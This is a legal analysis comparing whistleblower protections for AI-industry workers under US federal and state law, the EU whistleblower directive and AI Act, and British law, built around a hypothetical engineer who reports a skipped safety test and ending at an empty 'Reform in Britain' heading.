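*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) concerned what the worker has to prove in the first stage. Trevor Murray wrote research reports for the bank UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to make his reports more favourable, although SEC rules required him to certify that they reflected his own views. UBS dismissed him in 2012, and a jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. The Second Circuit overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not required proof of retaliatory intent. In February 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that the worker must prove that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer acted out of hostility.

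A manager at a technology company may honestly believe that removing an engineer clears an obstacle to a launch. If he sees the engineer as an obstacle partly because the engineer reported a skipped test, his lack of malice is no defence.

Murray won in the Supreme Court, but in February 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, the Second Circuit overturned the verdict in his favor again, by two votes to one, and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority thought this could have allowed the jury to find for Murray even if his report had not actually influenced UBS.

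### What the remedies are worth to someone paid in shares

Reinstatement can be more valuable to a technology worker than any payment because it could let her shares resume vesting, but it also returns her to the managers who dismissed her. Judges may award future lost earnings instead if they think the relationship has broken down. During a preliminary order, OSHA sometimes accepts "economic reinstatement," in which the employer pays the worker but keeps her away from the workplace. It is less clear whether her shares would vest during that time.

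Back pay covers what the engineer would have earned, minus what she earned elsewhere. Suppose she has a salary of $300,000 and a $2 million share grant that vests evenly over four years. The company dismisses her after one year. She is out of work for six months, then takes a job that pays $250,000 with no equity. She wins her case two years after the dismissal.

Her lost salary is $225,000. Half her grant would also have vested in those two years, and if the share price has doubled since the company awarded it, that half is now worth $2 million, almost nine times her lost salary. The last quarter of the grant might still vest if she gets her job back. The value of her case depends mostly on how the court treats the lost shares.

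Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she could claim the shares as back pay or as special damages, which cover other losses. The distinction matters more under Dodd-Frank, which doubles only back pay and does not mention other damages. She could collect about $4.45 million if the court counted the shares as back pay, but $450,000 if it counted only her salary. She has a good argument for the larger amount because courts commonly include lost benefits in back pay, but the company would have a $4 million incentive to contest it.

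The court would also have to value shares that do not trade on an exchange. The engineer might propose the price from the latest funding round, while the company might point out that investors in those rounds usually buy a class of shares with better rights than employees' shares. A recent tender offer would be a better guide, because employees sold their own shares in it. The two sides could also disagree about the valuation date. If the price rose sharply after the dismissal, valuing the shares on each vesting date could give her much less than valuing them on the day she won. If the company later failed, cash could be worth far more to her than the shares she lost.

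Sanford Wadler, the top lawyer at the laboratory equipment maker Bio-Rad, reported suspected bribery internally. In 2017 a jury awarded him $2.96 million in back pay, which Dodd-Frank doubled, and $5 million in punitive damages under California law. After the Supreme Court decided *Digital Realty*, he lost the extra $2.96 million because he had not gone to the SEC before his dismissal. An appeals court also overturned his Sarbanes-Oxley verdict in 2019, but he kept the remaining $7.96 million because of his state-law claim.

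Compensation for distress and reputational damage tends to be smaller than the value of the shares a technology worker might lose. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at the oil services company Halliburton, reported suspected accounting violations to the SEC, and the company revealed his name to his colleagues. In 2014, the Fifth Circuit upheld an award of $30,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley for the harm this caused him. A worker at a leading AI company could have more than $30,000 in shares vesting in a single month.

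## State law and the pending federal AI bill

State law can protect a worker whom no federal statute covers, but her rights then depend on where she works. California law matters most for AI workers because most of the leading American AI companies are based there. Several also have offices in New York. A pending Senate bill, S. 1792, would give AI workers the same rights in every state.

| Law | Workers | Reports | Recipients |
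|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of statutes or regulations | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies |
| California SB 53 | AI developers' employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's rules for developers | State Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, some colleagues |
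| S. 1792 (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; failures to respond to danger; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can act |

### California's general law

Section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. It also forbids an employer to punish an employee because the employer thinks she may report something later. Employees can sue in state court without first complaining to an agency.

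California makes these claims easier to prove than many other states do. Wallen Lawson (not the plaintiff in the Fidelity case) sold paint for PPG in home-improvement stores. He said his manager told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back, and he reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, citing missed sales targets. A federal trial court ruled against him because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that he did not have to show pretext, only that his report contributed to the dismissal. Section 1102.6 of the state Labor Code, which governs these claims, uses essentially the same burden of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley.

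Since 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason, or avoid it by waiting until the 90 days have passed. The presumption would help the hypothetical engineer whose company dismissed her 31 days after she went to the compliance office, especially if the timing were her only evidence.

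The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that section 1102.5 excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them for red-teaming. The section also excludes reports of dangers that break no law. It does not restrict an employer's action against an employee who has breached the confidentiality of trade secrets, so an AI company might argue that a report full of unpublished test results falls outside the law. The engineer could invoke the federal trade-secret immunity, but she might have to go to court to establish it.

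### States where danger is enough

New York's Labor Law 740 used to be weaker than California's law. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), a nuclear laboratory worker who had reported a suspected violation lost his case because he could not show that one had occurred. New York's legislature rewrote the law, effective January 2022. It now protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer is breaking the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In New York, the hypothetical engineer would not need to find a rule that required the skipped test.

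A New York worker must usually tell a supervisor before she goes to a public body and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The law makes exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes her supervisor already knows and will not act. Dodd-Frank creates the opposite incentive, because it does not protect purely internal reports.

New York and Illinois protect workers who report a substantial and specific danger, as well as those who report violations. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that does this, but Illinois has done so since January 2025, when an amendment to its general whistleblower law took effect. Neither state requires the danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

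In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which sets rules for AI developers. The San Francisco Public Press reports that AI companies had lobbied her to copy California's SB 53 and that the bill's sponsors resisted some of the changes. New York will rely on Labor Law 740, a general employment law, to protect AI workers who report dangers. This will give them broader protection than Californians have under SB 53, which was written specifically for AI.

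In Utah, HB 286 would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. The White House told the state senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate.

### What SB 53 covers

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

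The whistleblower provisions cover only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The provisions would probably cover an engineer who runs safety tests but not a payroll engineer who came across the results.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety if it results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

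- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The threshold leaves out harms that build up gradually. If a chatbot gave 60 people dangerous medical advice in separate conversations, their injuries would probably not count as one incident. Even if they did, bad medical advice is not on the list.

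The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, and SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as section 1102.6. She can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Companies must send their own reports of critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*, but SB 53's whistleblower provisions do not name that office as a recipient for employees' reports. If an employee followed the companies' example and reported a violation of the law there, section 1102.5 would still protect her, because it covers reports to any government agency.

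Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and share reports quarterly with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with requiring this channel and making employers post notices of workers' rights, but finds its protections inadequate overall.

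A worker who sues under SB 53 can recover her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask the court for a temporary injunction while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it. The engineer on an H-1B visa would have to persuade a judge within weeks for an injunction to help her.

SB 53 may help her most by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, although that provision does not mention whistleblowers. CalMatters (2025) reports that fines can reach $1 million per violation. If the company promised the test in its framework, skipping it violated a state statute. Section 1102.5 then protects any employee who reports the violation, whether or not she works on safety. A company could reduce this risk by promising less, since "We will conduct appropriate evaluations" is much harder to violate than a promise to run a named test before every release.

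### The late amendments

Legislators replaced dozens of lines of SB 53 between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before it passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Earlier drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The amendments limited protection to employees in safety roles and narrowed the dangers they could report. A 5 September amendment also excluded harm from the federal government's lawful activity, although the Defense Department had announced partnerships with four leading AI companies in July.

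Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had raised concerns about insiders revealing proprietary information. He thought that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall details of the late changes. A Senate committee released letters from companies and other groups but no direct communications with Wiener's office. The evidence shows that companies wanted narrower protection and got it, but it does not show which of them, if any, asked for the final wording.

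SB 53 covers foreseeable risks, which have not yet caused harm, so the newspaper goes too far when its comparison with other laws lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The newspaper itself acknowledges that a worker can warn of a catastrophe in advance. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said that a worker would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a danger would cause. The law requires only reasonable cause, not proof, but estimating whether a flaw could injure 20 people or 60 is still difficult, and a worker who is unsure whether the law covers her report may stay silent.

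New York had protected reports of unsafe practices that may be legal since 2022, though Wiener defended SB 53 as the first law he knew of to do so. A better defence of SB 53 is that a narrower bill could become law after Newsom vetoed Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. SB 1047 would have protected virtually everyone who worked on AI development, but it would also have required safeguards before a model's release and created a new state agency. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes, Newsom accepted the need for safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors. The message is weak evidence that broad whistleblower protection would have kept SB 53 from becoming law.

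Early reactions to SB 53 suggest the opposite. Before the late amendments, when the bill's whistleblower protections were still broad, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* reported that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of SB 53.

### What S. 1792 would protect

U.S. Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect workers who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability", or conduct they reasonably believe to be either.

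One part of the bill's definition of "AI violation" covers any breach of federal law that is related to, or occurs during, the development, deployment or use of AI. Read literally, this could include underpaying engineers while they build a model. It does not include breaches of state law, so a company that ignored the framework it published under SB 53 would not commit an AI violation on that ground alone.

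The other branch covers a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting workers who disclose such a danger, but the wording is slightly narrower. If an engineer discovers that a model can help people make pathogens, and her manager fires her an hour after she tells him, the company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond to the danger she reported. She would have a better case if the company had already skipped the relevant test. Legislators could remove the doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

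A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone steal technology at or near the state of the art. The worker would not have to show that the theft would endanger anyone. A report that too many employees could copy an advanced model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would probably qualify.

The definition of AI excludes from "artificial system" any common commercial product in which AI is embedded, such as a word processor. A company might use this exclusion to contest a report about an assistant built into office software. The worker could answer that another part of the definition covers AI techniques as well as systems.

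S. 1792 would cover far more people than SB 53. It covers former employees and contractors, and its definition of an employer is not limited to AI developers, so it could protect a nurse who reports that her hospital uses a dangerous diagnostic model. It does not cover unpaid testers, because it applies only to workers who receive some compensation from the employer. The 2025 text already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them.

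Under the bill, a worker could report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to address the problem. The bill does not explicitly require the agency to be federal, and it does not mention the press. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would remain a risky choice because it tests models but does not regulate them.

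A worker who wins her case would get her job back with her seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that double back pay can serve much the same purpose as punitive damages, which are harder to win. The bill does not offer workers a reward for useful information.

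The bill could also make it matter less whether lost shares count as back pay. In the earlier example, the engineer would recover only $450,000 under Dodd-Frank if the court did not treat her $2 million in lost shares as back pay. Under S. 1792, the same court might still award the value of the shares once, as compensatory damages, for a total of about $2.45 million.

No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. But the bill would not penalise a company for writing an agreement that appeared to forbid reporting.

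### A six-year limit with a much shorter one inside it

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts the bill's six-year limit with a three-year period under the law for federal employees. The comparison makes the bill look more generous than it is, because the six years apply to a lawsuit in federal court, which a worker can bring only after complaining to the Labor Department and waiting 180 days without a final decision.

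The deadline for that complaint comes from AIR21, the aviation law whose rules and procedures S. 1792 adopts. AIR21 gives a worker 90 days from the retaliation to complain. If a company fired the engineer on 1 March 2027, she would have until about the end of May. If she waited until March 2028, the department would normally dismiss her complaint as late, and once that dismissal became final she would no longer meet the condition for suing. The department can excuse a late complaint in unusual circumstances, for example if the employer misled her, but simply not knowing the deadline is rarely enough.

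A court would probably enforce both the three-month deadline for filing a complaint and the six-year deadline for suing. A worker who missed the first might argue that Congress would not have allowed six years for a lawsuit if she could lose the right to sue after three months. But the six-year limit would still stop a worker who complained on time from waiting indefinitely to move her case to court.

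The problem seems to come from combining parts of two earlier laws. Dodd-Frank has almost the same six-year provision, but it lets workers go straight to court. Sarbanes-Oxley sends them through the Labor Department under AIR21's procedure but gives them 180 days to file a complaint. Unless S. 1792 adds a similar deadline, AI workers would have 90 days, half as long as Sarbanes-Oxley gives people who report fraud.

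The bill's six-year deadline for suing may be shorter than it looks. The text bars a lawsuit filed more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew the important facts. A dismissed worker usually knows those facts at once, so read literally, the bill gives her three years. But the bill also sets a ten-year maximum, which makes sense only if some lawsuits can start after six years. This suggests that the drafters meant the later of the two dates to apply.

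### The bill in December 2026

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the committee responsible for S. 1792 in June 2025 to support the bill. The bill has not become law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of a vote.

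Grassley then tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, a procedure that a single senator can block. The Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. No published account appears to name a senator who objected.

The defence bill was still open to changes at the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export controls to the final version. If the whistleblower protections do not become law through either bill before this Congress ends, their sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

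A rival effort began with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft included whistleblower protections, but they rate Grassley's bill as stronger. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan later split up the draft and put its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. That bill would require developers of frontier models to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review.

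The FRONTIER Act could affect whistleblowers even without mentioning them. Broadband Breakfast reports that section 9(b) would block state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. If it blocked SB 53's framework rule, a company that skipped a test would no longer violate SB 53, and a worker who reported the skipped test could lose section 1102.5 protection. The worker could keep that protection if federal law required the company to follow its own safety plan, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law.

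According to Trahan's summary of 19 November, the revised bill would not override state laws that are more protective. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting, which would create more federal duties whose violation workers could report.

### How broad protection should be

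Critics of S. 1792 mostly want to strengthen it. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) supports passing the bill, preferably with changes. Sayidali and colleagues, who include AIWI's founder, want a rule like the SEC's that would make it illegal to impose a silencing agreement. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when courts would not enforce them. Workers often do not know that these agreements are unenforceable. The critics' argument is strong because S. 1792's ban on waivers mainly helps workers who know their rights or can pay a lawyer to explain them.

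They also want the bill to protect unpaid red-teamers and academics. A company can't fire these testers, but it can suspend their accounts or sue them. Banning all such suspensions would go too far, since companies need to cut off people who misuse their models. A narrower rule could forbid companies from withdrawing access because of a protected report, although companies and testers would then argue about motive, as employers and workers do now.

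Their third proposal would name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. S. 1792 forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might already cover a former employee whom a company excludes from a share sale. One added sentence would spare her from litigating the question.

The main objection to broad protection is that it would produce more false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's safety staff send regulators 20 reports a year, of which ten identify a real danger. A broader law then prompts other employees to send 100 more, of which 15 identify further real dangers and 85 are mistaken. If each mistaken report took an investigator a week, the 85 would take one person less than two years. That would be worth the time if any of the 15 dangers could kill people, but not if all of them were minor. The company would also spend time answering the mistaken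 reports.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem by limiting who can report, but a job title only roughly indicates how good someone's evidence is. An infrastructure engineer may be the first to notice that outsiders can access a model's weights, and a safety researcher can misread a test. The reasonable-belief standard instead screens reports by the evidence behind them.

Companies have a better argument about trade secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* acknowledges the conflict but prefers S. 1792 to SB 53 because, it argues, the federal bill protects more workers and reports while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. Protecting only reports made to officials or inside the company reduces the risk of a leak. But S. 1792 would protect a report to any member of Congress, and the Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. A company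 would have little recourse if a member read its test results aloud there.

Security reports carry a further risk, because a precise account of how someone could steal a model would also help a thief. A worker might send that account to a congressional office by ordinary email, and S. 1792 does not create a secure way to deliver it. If the bill excluded security lapses, workers would be afraid to report weaknesses that thieves could use. Congress could instead name an office with secure systems to receive such reports, while still protecting a worker who reasonably reported elsewhere.

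## The European Union and the United Kingdom

Employers in most European countries need a reason to dismiss someone, so workers there already have more protection than at-will employees in the United States. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive adds protection for people who report breaches of EU law. The directive binds governments rather than companies, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law that meets the minimum standards. A worker in Dublin, for example, relies on the Irish law.

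### What the directive requires

The directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers, job applicants and former workers. It also protects anyone who helps the worker report, and colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish instead. An unpaid tester would have a better chance of protection under the directive than under S. 1792, the pending American bill.

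The report must concern a breach of EU law, not just a danger. The directive covers ten listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection, and privacy and network security, as well as the EU's finances and internal market. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording, such as running a required test on a weakened version of a model so that it passes. A worker can also report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it, so she does not lose protection if she makes an honest mistake about either.

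Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of the acknowledgement, tell the worker what it has done or plans to do. Workers can instead go straight to a public authority, which also has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Governments are supposed to encourage workers to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. Going to the press carries stricter conditions.

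Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A worker who reports anonymously and is later identified still has full protection.

### Proof, remedies and contracts

The directive's rule on proof favours workers more than most American laws do. The worker has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". California's presumption is similar but lasts only 90 days.

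Under the directive, the hypothetical engineer who lost her job along with 39 colleagues would initially need to show only that she made a report and was dismissed. The company would then have to explain why it chose her, even if she had no evidence of her manager's complaint that she "blocks launches".

It is less clear how convincing that explanation has to be. In the earlier example, a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway did not meet the American "clear and convincing" standard. The directive sets no such standard, so a court that requires only that the explanation be more likely than not might side with the company. However, she would win if the court followed the directive's recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, and which call for the employer to show that its action was not linked to the report in any way.

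Member states must provide full compensation and access to interim relief, such as an order to keep paying the worker while a case continues. They must also penalise employers that retaliate, obstruct a report or bring vexatious lawsuits. National law sets the details, which weakens these protections. For example, German legislators dropped compensation for distress from their bill in the final negotiations in 2023.

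Contracts cannot remove these rights, and the ban on waivers expressly covers arbitration agreements signed before the dispute. A worker who needed to reveal confidential information to expose a breach is not liable for doing so. If the company sues her over trade secrets, she can rely on her report to ask the court to dismiss the case. She is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, such as hacking into a server. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a European worker from making a protected report, though it might still restrict general criticism of the company.

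### Late and uneven national laws

Governments had until 17 December 2021 to pass their laws, and many missed the deadline. Germany's took effect in July 2023 and Poland's in September 2024. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took several late states to the EU's Court of Justice. In April 2024 the court ordered Poland to pay €7 million, plus €40,000 for each further day of delay. In March 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million, the Czech Republic €2.3 million, Hungary €1.75 million, Estonia €500,000 plus a daily penalty, and Luxembourg €375,000.

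These rulings punished governments for being late and did not decide whether their eventual laws were good enough. In a guide for AI workers, Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Koch of AIWI write that every member state had adopted a law by July 2025. But they also cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' laws, including in which breaches they cover and how they protect workers from retaliation. A worker whose national law falls short may have to persuade a court to interpret it in line with the directive, which is a slow and uncertain way to get a job back.

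### What the AI Act added

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the act. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that before then, a worker who reported a breach of the act had no automatic protection from retaliation, although some reports already qualified for protection under other headings, such as product safety or privacy.

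On the same day, the Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose AI models, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, look for and reduce serious risks, and keep them secure. Skipping a safety test can therefore breach EU law even if no American law required the test.

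The one-sentence rule leaves a technical problem because legislators did not add the AI Act to the list in the whistleblower directive, as they had when they passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022 and rules on crypto-assets in 2023. Some national whistleblower laws rely on similar lists, so a company could argue that a report about AI falls outside them. The worker would answer that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. But the sentence she relies on refers to a directive, and a directive normally cannot impose duties on a private employer until a government has put them into national law. Koivula and Koch expected a lag in some countries. A short amendment to each national list would fix the problem.

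Legislators revised the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes and shows none to Article 87. The amendments affect what workers can report, however, because they postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. A company that skips a risk assessment for its hiring software in early 2027 may therefore not be infringing the act. The amendments did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

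The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a worker could report risks from a model that the company uses only internally. If the company plans to release the model in Europe without a required test, the worker could argue that a breach is very likely to occur. If it has no such plans, then even if the model is dangerous, the worker may have nothing to report under the act.

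### Reporting to the AI Office

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since the July amendments, it has also been solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025 and now runs three separate channels. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) compares them.

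| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems the office supervises | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes |
| Complaints Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches involving AI systems the office supervises, but not the duties of general-purpose model providers | No |
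| Downstream channel | Companies that build on another provider's model | Breaches of the model provider's duties | No |

An engineer who used the complaints tool by mistake could put herself at risk, because it would require her name and contact details. It also would not cover her report about a general-purpose model.

The whistleblower tool gives the worker a secure inbox for answering the office's questions anonymously. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether the matter is within its powers. It then gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Anonymity depends on the content of the report as well as the software. If only four people knew that a test had been skipped, the company could probably guess who reported it.

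The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. The AI Office can investigate a company's model, but it cannot reinstate a dismissed worker. Retaliation claims go to a national court or tribunal.

The office may also struggle to follow up on technical reports. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. It still started quickly, sending its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A specific tip could help a small team decide which documents to ask for.

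### The engineer in Dublin and in San Francisco

If the hypothetical engineer worked in Dublin, she would almost certainly be protected. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, as well as reports of breaches of EU law, so she could rely on the danger itself and avoid any dispute about the AI Act. She could report to her employer or the AI Office. Koivula and Koch noted in 2025 that Ireland had not yet named a regulator to receive reports about AI, but its Protected Disclosures Commissioner accepts reports and passes them on.

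If the company dismissed her, she would have 21 days to ask a court for interim relief and six months to bring a claim. Compensation for unfair dismissal can reach five years' pay, which is generous by European standards but might not cover the loss of a large share grant. If only her $300,000 salary counted towards the limit, she could recover at most $1.5 million this way, less than the value of the shares she lost in the earlier example.

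If the same engineer worked on the same model in San Francisco, her employer would still be in breach of the AI Act, which applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office could accept her report and fine the company. But Koivula and Koch explain that the directive protects her only if EU law governs her working relationship. An American under a Californian contract would not meet that condition, though by their account someone working abroad under an EU employment contract would.

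California law does not clearly fill the gap, because section 1102.5 covers federal, state and local laws, and the AI Act is a European Union law. This may be a problem for Devin Kim, who alleges that a manager at xAI misrepresented a model's metrics to avoid a European audit. The San Francisco engineer would be safer if she could show that the skipped test also broke an American rule, such as SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their published frameworks, and if she also reported it to the California Attorney General. AIWI adds that American insiders who use the AI Office's channel may qualify for Securities and Exchange Commission protection, but advises them to consult a lawyer first.

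Her employer may also have made a promise that applies in California. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The engineer could not sue under the code, but the AI Office might ask a signatory why it had dismissed her. Apart from that, her main protection would be anonymity.

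### The British law

The United Kingdom left the EU before the directive's deadline and never adopted it. British workers rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protections to general employment law. The act covers employees, agency workers and many contractors, but not volunteers or people who are genuinely self-employed.

A British worker can report that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. She does not have to identify a broken law or show that the danger is "substantial and specific", as she would in New York. She must reasonably believe that her information tends to show the danger and that reporting it is in the public interest. She must also give facts, so "We released the model without the pathogen test" would probably qualify, but "we release models too quickly" probably would not. George Geary, who lost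 his case in Pennsylvania after warning that steel tubing was unsafe, would have had a good claim under British law.

The British rule on causation is harder for a dismissed worker than the American contributing-factor test. Her dismissal claim succeeds only if her report was the only or main reason for the dismissal, although a claim over a demotion or a denied bonus succeeds if the report materially influenced the decision. A company that dismissed an engineer mainly to save money and partly because of her report could therefore defeat her dismissal claim in Britain but might lose under Sarbanes-Oxley.

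British judges have made it harder for employers to hide the main reason for a dismissal. Kay Jhuti told her line manager at Royal Mail that she suspected colleagues of breaking the rules on offers to customers. He then built a false case that her work was poor, and another manager dismissed her on that basis. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the real reason for the dismissal was her report, even though the manager who dismissed her had acted in good faith.

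A dismissed employee can ask an employment tribunal for interim relief, but she must apply within seven days of losing her job. She has to show a "pretty good chance" of winning at the full hearing, which is difficult before she has seen the company's documents. If she succeeds and the company will not take her back, the tribunal can order it to keep paying her until the case ends, and she keeps that money even if she loses.

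Compensation for whistleblowers has no upper limit, which matters to someone with unvested shares. An agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, so a confidentiality clause could not stop the engineer from reporting the skipped test in a way the act protects.

The British act's main weakness is that it relies on workers to enforce it after the harm is done. Most private employers have no general duty to provide a reporting channel or investigate a concern, although financial regulators require channels at many firms. No public authority fines companies for retaliating. A tribunal decides why the worker lost her job, but it cannot order the company to act on her safety concern. It can send her allegations to a suitable regulator if one exists and she consents.

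### No British regulator for frontier AI

The UK government keeps a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, to whom workers can report with almost as much protection as when they report inside their company. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the prescribed person's remit and that the information is substantially true.

No regulator on the list appears to be responsible for frontier AI as such. The Information Commissioner covers personal data, Ofcom covers online safety, and the Health and Safety Executive covers risks from work activities. An engineer could report to one of them if, for example, a chatbot leaked medical records or a robot injured a technician. A report that a model could help someone make a pathogen does not fit any of them well. Members of Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters within another listed body's remit.

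The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would understand an AI engineer's safety report best, but it does not appear to be on the UK's list of prescribed persons for whistleblowing. If the engineer went there without first telling her employer, a tribunal might apply the stricter conditions that govern disclosures to the press. The government could add the institute to the list through secondary legislation, without a new act of Parliament. But some companies voluntarily give the institute access to their models, and they might share less if it also collected complaints from their staff.

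### Reform in Britain

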